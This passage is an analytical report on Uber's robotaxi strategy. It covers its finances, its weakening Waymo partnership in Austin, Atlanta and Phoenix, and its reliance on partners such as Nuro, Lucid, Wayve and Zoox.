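Shareholders also expect Uber to buy back its own stock, which increases each remaining shareholder's stake. Uber aims to spend about half its free cash flow on buybacks. With free cash flow of $10 billion a year, that leaves about $5 billion for acquisitions, robotaxis and everything else. Uber could spend $2 billion of that on robotaxis each year, but a large acquisition would then be harder to finance without debt.

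Uber's buybacks fell from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $510 million in the second, when it spent about $4 billion building a stake in Delivery Hero, a German food delivery company it has agreed to acquire. Robotaxis were not the main reason for the drop. Krishnamurthy said buybacks would return to normal in "months, not quarters". In November he told investors that Uber would hold its self-driving investments to demanding standards, ABC Bourse reported.

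### Swings in reported profit

As with Aurora, changes in the value of Uber's stakes count toward its net income and can hide the performance of its own business:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Pre-tax effect of revaluing stakes | $1.6 billion gain | $476 million loss |
| Net income | $2.4 billion | $512 million |

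Uber's net income fell almost 80 percent from one quarter to the next, mostly because of the revaluations. Robotaxi stakes probably explain only part of this, because Uber's $12.5 billion in investments at the end of June also included older stakes in Didi and Grab. But Lucid and Rivian are listed companies with volatile share prices, so larger stakes in them would add to the swings in net income. Nuro is private, so its value on Uber's books may change less often but more abruptly, for example when it raises money at a new price.

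Uber warns investors to expect these swings and points them to its operating results. Those results are a reasonable way to judge its ride and delivery businesses, but a fall in the value of its Lucid or Nuro shares would become a real loss if Uber sold them for less than it paid.

In the third quarter Uber's operating income rose 30 percent from a year earlier, and customers spent $59.8 billion through its apps, up 20 percent. Free cash flow was $2.54 billion. Szumski kept his estimate of Uber's value at $76 a share because uncertainty about how quickly and on what terms Uber will deploy robotaxis offset the strong growth in deliveries. About 700 driverless cars are expected by the end of the year, so the quarter's results contain almost no evidence of what a large robotaxi fleet would earn.

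## The risk of depending on suppliers that can become rivals

Waymo is Uber's most capable self-driving partner and its strongest competitor in robotaxis. Its cars carry Uber's customers in Austin and Atlanta, but in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix riders book them through Waymo's own app. If Waymo stops working with Uber, it can keep its cars in Austin and Atlanta and serve the same riders through its own app.

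### From Phoenix to Atlanta

Waymo and Uber agreed in May 2023 to offer robotaxis in Phoenix, five years after they settled Waymo's trade-secrets suit. Waymo already had its own app there and kept it, so Uber's customers were only an extra source of trips.

In September 2024, Uber and Waymo announced a much larger role for Uber in Austin and Atlanta. According to Vimal (2026), riders there can book a Waymo only through Uber, which manages the fleet with a company called Avomo. When the Austin service opened in March 2025, Fortune (2025) described the alliance as Waymo's way of expanding into more cities. The Atlanta service opened in June. By then, Fortune (2025) reported, about 100 driverless Waymos were operating in Austin, where Tesla had just started with about a dozen cars, each with a human supervisor.

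Over the next 13 months, Waymo announced no new cities with Uber but opened its own service in several, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. In the same period, it withdrew from the Phoenix arrangement. The withdrawal came in May 2026, and riders noticed before either company confirmed it, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*. Waymo moved the cars back into its own fleet, where they also make deliveries for DoorDash, one of Uber's main competitors in food delivery. Uber said it was preparing to offer another developer's cars in Phoenix but did not name the developer.

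### What ends in January 2028

In July 2026 Uber confirmed that Waymo would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. An Uber spokesperson said Waymo plans to offer the app "alongside their existing deployment with Uber", and the current cars will stay on Uber's app until at least May 2028, when the contract expires. This is a narrower change than the complete break suggested by the headline of Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

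| Period | Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta | Other developers' cars on Uber there |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 2028 | Only through Uber | Not allowed |
| January to May 2028 | Through both apps | Allowed |
| After May 2028 | Through Waymo's app; no agreement announced for Uber | Allowed |

Exclusivity therefore ends in January, and the whole arrangement could end four months later. Vimal, citing the Financial Times, reports that Waymo has internally discussed leaving its agreements with Uber. In November Uber still planned to list Waymo rides for as long as the agreement lasted, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026).

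Exclusivity has also restricted Uber. It plans to offer Nuro's cars in Houston by mid-2027, according to *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026), but it cannot add them in Austin until Waymo's exclusivity there ends. Uber's spokesperson presented the end of exclusivity as an opportunity to bring in other developers, but Uber's shares fell more than 4 percent on the day of the announcement and closed below $66, according to *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026).

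### Why Waymo wants its own riders

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained the decision in a Bloomberg interview that Slashdot quotes. She said Waymo worked with partners early on because it "didn't have the scale", but a customer who ordered an Uber could not be sure of getting a Waymo, which she called "a little bit of a crapshoot". Riders who already used Waymo's app in other cities wanted the same service everywhere, and Waymo wanted a direct relationship with them.

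Her complaint is about what Uber considers its main advantage. Uber keeps robotaxis busy by mixing them with human drivers and sending whichever suits the trip, but for Waymo, this hides its product behind another company's brand. Better dispatch cannot fully resolve the conflict, because a rider who is guaranteed a Waymo may have to wait while a human driver sits nearby.

The companies have also disagreed about daily operations. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, says that Waymo questioned Uber's routing and the cleanliness of the cars, while Uber complained of limits on how it could deploy them. People familiar with the dispute blamed Uber's routing for a group of Waymos getting lost in Atlanta in May 2026. Uber wrote to Waymo about Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of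 whom may have wanted to blame the other side. But they show how problems can arise when one company dispatches the cars and another supplies the driving software, which is how Uber and Nuro will divide the work.

Each company has also lobbied for rules that would hurt the other. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers provide at least 85 percent of trips on any robotaxi platform during a three-year pilot. Uber could meet this requirement easily, but Waymo's own app, which has no human drivers, could not operate. Waymo favored high license fees for new self-driving operators, which would be a small expense for Alphabet but a larger one for the young developers Uber is funding.

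Slower robotaxi expansion gives Uber more time. On Uber's August 2026 call, Khosrowshahi said that companies sometimes have to slow down to get regulation that lasts, and he cited emergency vehicles, school buses and power failures as real problems. He was right about the problems, since Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses despite a strong overall injury record. His caution also suits Uber's commercial interest, because he said on the same call that Uber had time to develop other partners.

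### Waymo's service is several times larger

Uber's own target for self-driving cars at the end of 2026 is less than a fifth of Waymo's present fleet:

| | Waymo | Self-driving cars on Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 4,000 | About 700 expected by the end of 2026 |
| Cities | 14 | 7 in August 2026; up to 15 planned by the end of the year |
| Trips per week | More than 500,000 | About 123,000 to 157,000 |
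| Trips per vehicle per day | About 18 | 25 to 32 |

The figures for Waymo's vehicles, cities and weekly trips come from the Bloomberg report on Mawakana's interview, and the figure of 700 Uber cars comes from ABC Bourse. The estimate of Uber's weekly trips applies Khosrowshahi's range of trips per car to all 700 cars. Waymo's 18 weekly trips per vehicle is its weekly total divided by its whole fleet. That fleet probably includes cars being tested or repaired, so the cars in service probably average more than 18.

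The two columns also overlap, because Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta count toward both. Uber has said it has hundreds of robotaxis in those cities, so its total of 700 would be much smaller without them. Uber expects to have more than 2,000 cars in 2027, but that would still be only about half of Waymo's current fleet, and Waymo is growing too.

Uber handles about 600 times as many trips a week, including food deliveries, as Waymo. But most of those trips are in places Waymo does not serve, so the ratio is a poor measure of competition in San Francisco or Phoenix.

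Waymo's next difficulty may be getting enough cars. Kalanick, who once tried to beat Waymo with ATG, now says Waymo is "obviously" ahead of Tesla and that its main challenges are manufacturing and scale, according to Electrek's *Former Uber CEO says Waymo ‘obviously’ ahead of Tesla in robotaxi race*. Waymo has begun deploying a cheaper robotaxi, the Ojai, which should help. Specialist fleet companies and Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, run some of Waymo's cars. Because Waymo can buy depots, charging and cleaning from others, riders are the main thing that only Uber can offer it in large numbers.

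### Will self-driving cars resemble AI models?

Khosrowshahi does not expect one self-driving developer to dominate. In August he told shareholders that AI had produced several leading models and a growing number of open ones, rather than the single model many people had once expected. Software companies choose among them by cost, speed and ability, and the model developers sell both directly and through other companies' platforms.

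He expects self-driving to develop in a similar way. Different developers would do best in different places and with different vehicles. Some would build their own apps but also connect their cars to Uber to reach more riders, as hotels sell rooms both on their own websites and through travel agencies. Uber would be the "commercialization platform", its name for a business that supplies riders, dispatch, fleet services, finance and insurance for other firms' self-driving cars.

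Khosrowshahi supported this with three events from the previous week. Nvidia had released Alpamayo, a driving model that other companies can download and adapt. Wayve had received a permit in Britain, and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had received approval to expand. These are signs of a crowded field, but none shows that a developer can match Waymo on the road.

The comparison with buyers of AI models is weakest on switching suppliers, which would take Uber much longer. A software company can often replace one AI model with another in days. If Uber wanted to replace Nuro's system in a Lucid, the new developer would have to choose sensors, learn how the car brakes, test the car for months and apply for permits. Building a thousand cars around one system commits Uber to it for years, so having several developers to choose from gives Uber less bargaining power than a buyer of AI models has.

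Safety further narrows Uber's choice of suppliers. No company can responsibly put a mediocre self-driving system on the road, though it might tolerate the errors of a cheap, mediocre model that sorts its email. Uber needs developers whose systems can run without a safety driver, because a robotaxi with an employee in the front seat saves no labor. Nuro began driverless testing of the Lucid robotaxi only in November 2026. Waymo is not the only company with driverless taxis, since Baidu and Pony run them in Chinese cities, but each still has to prove its system on European roads and satisfy European regulators before that experience helps Uber there.

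On the August call, Khosrowshahi cited estimates that AI had taken 20 percent of search to show that self-driving cars were spreading much more slowly. The comparison is less reassuring for Uber than he suggests, because the figure also shows how quickly a new technology can change the way customers reach a service they used to find through an established intermediary. Some of that AI search happens inside the established search engines, which have adapted to the technology rather than simply losing searches to it. Uber hopes to do the same, but it does not own the self-driving technology it would need.

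Phoenix offers the most direct evidence so far. It was the only city where Waymo sold rides through both its own app and Uber, an arrangement Khosrowshahi predicts will become common. Waymo ended it after nearly three years. One city is a small sample, and Waymo may have wanted the cars elsewhere or had other disputes with Uber. Austin and Atlanta will provide a second test if Waymo keeps cars on Uber after May 2028, when it will no longer have to.

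A better argument for Uber is that a robotaxi company pays for its cars even when they are idle, whereas an AI developer can rent computing power by the hour. The robotaxi company could therefore gain by sending spare cars to Uber. That would keep Uber in business as an outlet for surplus cars, a much weaker position than being the main way to book a robotaxi.

Khosrowshahi is probably right that several developers will succeed. But Uber also needs the best of them to decide that access to its riders is worth the commission, and so far the strongest developer has moved toward its own app.

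### Did Uber gain share where robotaxis are common?

Uber says that competition from robotaxis has not hurt it. In August it reported a higher market share than a year earlier in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, both across each city and within the areas where robotaxis operate. It sees "strong evidence" that robotaxis are likely to expand the whole market, as cheap or novel rides attract new customers.

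Uber gave no figures, and it did not define the market. The definition matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose Lyft loses riders in a city while Waymo triples its trips:

| | Uber trips | Lyft trips | Waymo trips | Uber's share with Waymo counted | Uber's share without Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 700,000 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 70 percent | 74 percent |
| Second year | 710,000 | 190,000 | 150,000 | 68 percent | 79 percent |

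Uber's share falls on one measure and rises on the other. Uber did not say whether it counts Waymo, but it probably does, since the comparison would otherwise have little to do with robotaxis.

Other changes could explain the gain. Uber used savings on insurance to lower its prices, particularly in California, and its trips in Los Angeles and San Francisco grew much faster than in the rest of the country. The soccer World Cup brought visitors to both areas in June, and a tourist is more likely to have Uber's app than Waymo's. Neither explanation fits Phoenix, but Waymo's cars were also available through Uber there until May, so for most of the year some robotaxi trips in Phoenix were Uber's.

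A rising share is still good news for Uber, and it counts against the simplest prediction, that riders leave as soon as Waymo arrives. But it does not show how much Uber earned from those riders. If Uber held its share by cutting prices, Waymo could have reduced Uber's profit without taking any of its customers. The result also covers only one year, when Waymo's fleet was small compared with what Waymo could build in five years.

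### How other partners are meant to help

Shortly before Uber announced its partnership with Nuro and Lucid in 2025, the newsletter The Road to Autonomy argued that Uber had to quickly "fragment the market" to reduce its dependence on Waymo. It predicted a deal that combined a carmaker with a developer such as Wayve or Nuro. Uber's investments since then fit that advice closely. If Uber helps several developers survive until they can run without safety drivers, no single developer can dictate terms to Uber. Khosrowshahi has said he wants "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", meaning good prices and contracts for Uber.

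The table covers Waymo and the partners whose robotaxi launches Khosrowshahi listed in August. The Waymo and Nuro entries describe late 2026. The others give Uber's plans as of August 5, and some of those services may have opened since.

| Partner | City | Safety driver | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Austin and Atlanta | No | Yes, through Uber only |
| Nuro and Lucid | San Francisco Bay Area | Driverless testing began in November | No; planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
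| Zoox | Las Vegas | Uber did not say | Planned by the end of 2026 |
| Wayve | London and Tokyo | Uber did not say | London planned within weeks of August 5; Tokyo by the end of 2026 |
| Baidu | London | Uber did not say | Planned by the end of 2026 |
| Pony and the Croatian company Verne | Zagreb | Uber did not say | Planned by the end of 2026 |
| Fleets using Nvidia's technology | Los Angeles and San Francisco | Not yet in service | Planned for 2027 |
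| Rivian | Possibly San Francisco and Miami | Not yet in service | Planned for 2028 |

Uber counts a city as live whether or not the cars have safety drivers, so its goal of 15 cities is a poor guide to how many will have driverless service. The fleets will also be small. Seven hundred cars in 15 cities would average about 47 per city, and because Austin and Atlanta have far more than that, most of the others must have fewer.

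These partners reduce different risks. Zoox gives Uber an alternative to Waymo, but it designs its own vehicle, has Amazon's money and runs its own app, so it could leave in the same way. Nvidia sells chips and software to other companies and has no taxi service, so it is much less likely to compete for Uber's riders. Uber hopes to have cars with Nvidia's technology in 28 cities by 2028. But Nvidia's chip also runs the Nuro Driver, and Nvidia has invested in Nuro, Wayve and Waabi. A shortage of its chips could delay several of Uber's alternatives to Waymo at once.

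London may be the first large city where Uber can test the strategy directly. Waymo is preparing to compete with Uber there, and Uber has arranged cars from Wayve and Baidu. In August Uber announced that Wayve's vehicles had received private hire licenses, which allow them to carry passengers who book in advance. If Wayve and Baidu offer a comparable service soon after Waymo arrives, Uber will have shown that it can compete without the market leader.

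### Lucid and Nuro may be too weak rather than too strong

Nuro and Lucid have no ride-hailing app and need Uber's orders, so neither is likely to become a rival soon, as Waymo has. The main risk with them is that they fail to deliver.

Lucid is cutting costs, and Khosrowshahi called the steps tough but necessary when he defended the company in August. His view may be biased, because Uber owns Lucid shares, has built its plans around Lucid's car, and has a representative of Lucid's main backer, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, on its board. The fund's support is the strongest reason to expect Lucid to survive.

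Even if Lucid survives, it might not deliver the robotaxis. Its contract allows it to drop the Gravity, and a company that needs to save money may drop a model that sells poorly. Nuro would then have spent years fitting its system to a discontinued vehicle. Most of Uber's order is for the midsize robotaxi, which Lucid does not expect to start building until late 2028. By then Waymo will have its own app in Austin and Atlanta. If Lucid is a year late, Uber will have to keep buying Gravitys at a higher price or find another carmaker.

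Nuro depends on Uber for most of the money that investors are known to have promised it since 2021, and for its first robotaxi customer. This gives Uber influence, but it also means that trouble at Uber or Lucid would quickly become trouble at Nuro. Suppose each of the three companies has a 90 percent chance of doing its part on time, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is:

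0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 percent

ATG had fewer such connections, because Volvo was already producing its cars in large numbers and Uber did the rest.

Several partnerships can make up for this. If Uber had three separate services, each with a 73 percent chance of being on time, the chance that all three would be late would be only 2 percent. The real figure would be higher, because the same event could delay them all. A fatal crash could lead regulators to tighten the rules for everyone, and a fall in Uber's share price could make it cut investment in several developers at once.

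If Nuro succeeds, it could license its system to Uber's rivals, such as Lyft or a carmaker that wants its own taxi service. Uber's shares in Nuro would then gain value, which would offset some of the harm. Uber has no such protection with Waymo, because it owns no stake in the company.

### AV Labs and the way back to building a driver

Uber is also trying to help weaker developers catch up by collecting driving data for them. The cars its AV Labs team is deploying can together record millions of miles a month. Three hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day would record 1.8 million miles over 30 days. ATG took years to gather a few million miles, and it used the data only for its own work.

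Most of those miles are uneventful and add little to a driving model's training. The useful work is finding and labeling the rare moments that matter for taxis, such as a passenger stepping into traffic from a double-parked car, so that developers can search for similar scenes. Models that learn driving from examples, including Nuro's, need many such scenes from many cities. Waymo has collected its own for years. Uber's shared data could narrow Waymo's lead, although recordings made with one sensor arrangement may need conversion before they can be used with another.

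Uber says AV Labs "is not an effort to rebuild the autonomous driver". That is accurate as long as the team records and labels driving while other companies decide how a car should respond. Nuro still has to train its model, fit it to the Lucid, prove that it is safe and answer for its mistakes. Those tasks made up much of ATG's work and cost.

Uber would clearly cross the line if it trained a model to control a car and tested it on public roads. In California it would need a testing permit in its own name, and outsiders would find out because the state publishes a list of permit holders. A less obvious step would be to adapt an open model such as Alpamayo with data from AV Labs and supply it to a carmaker. Uber might still describe that as infrastructure, but it would be choosing how the car drives and would share responsibility when the car drove badly.

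This would be cheaper to attempt than ATG was in 2015, because Uber would start with a published model and a supply of data. But it would still have to do the long, expensive work of removing the safety driver, which ATG never managed. Nuro and Wayve would also be relying on a partner that had begun to compete with them, as Uber now is with Waymo. They might withhold their plans from Uber or look for riders elsewhere. Uber has good reason to keep its promise while it has several healthy suppliers, but much less if Waymo leaves and the others fall behind.
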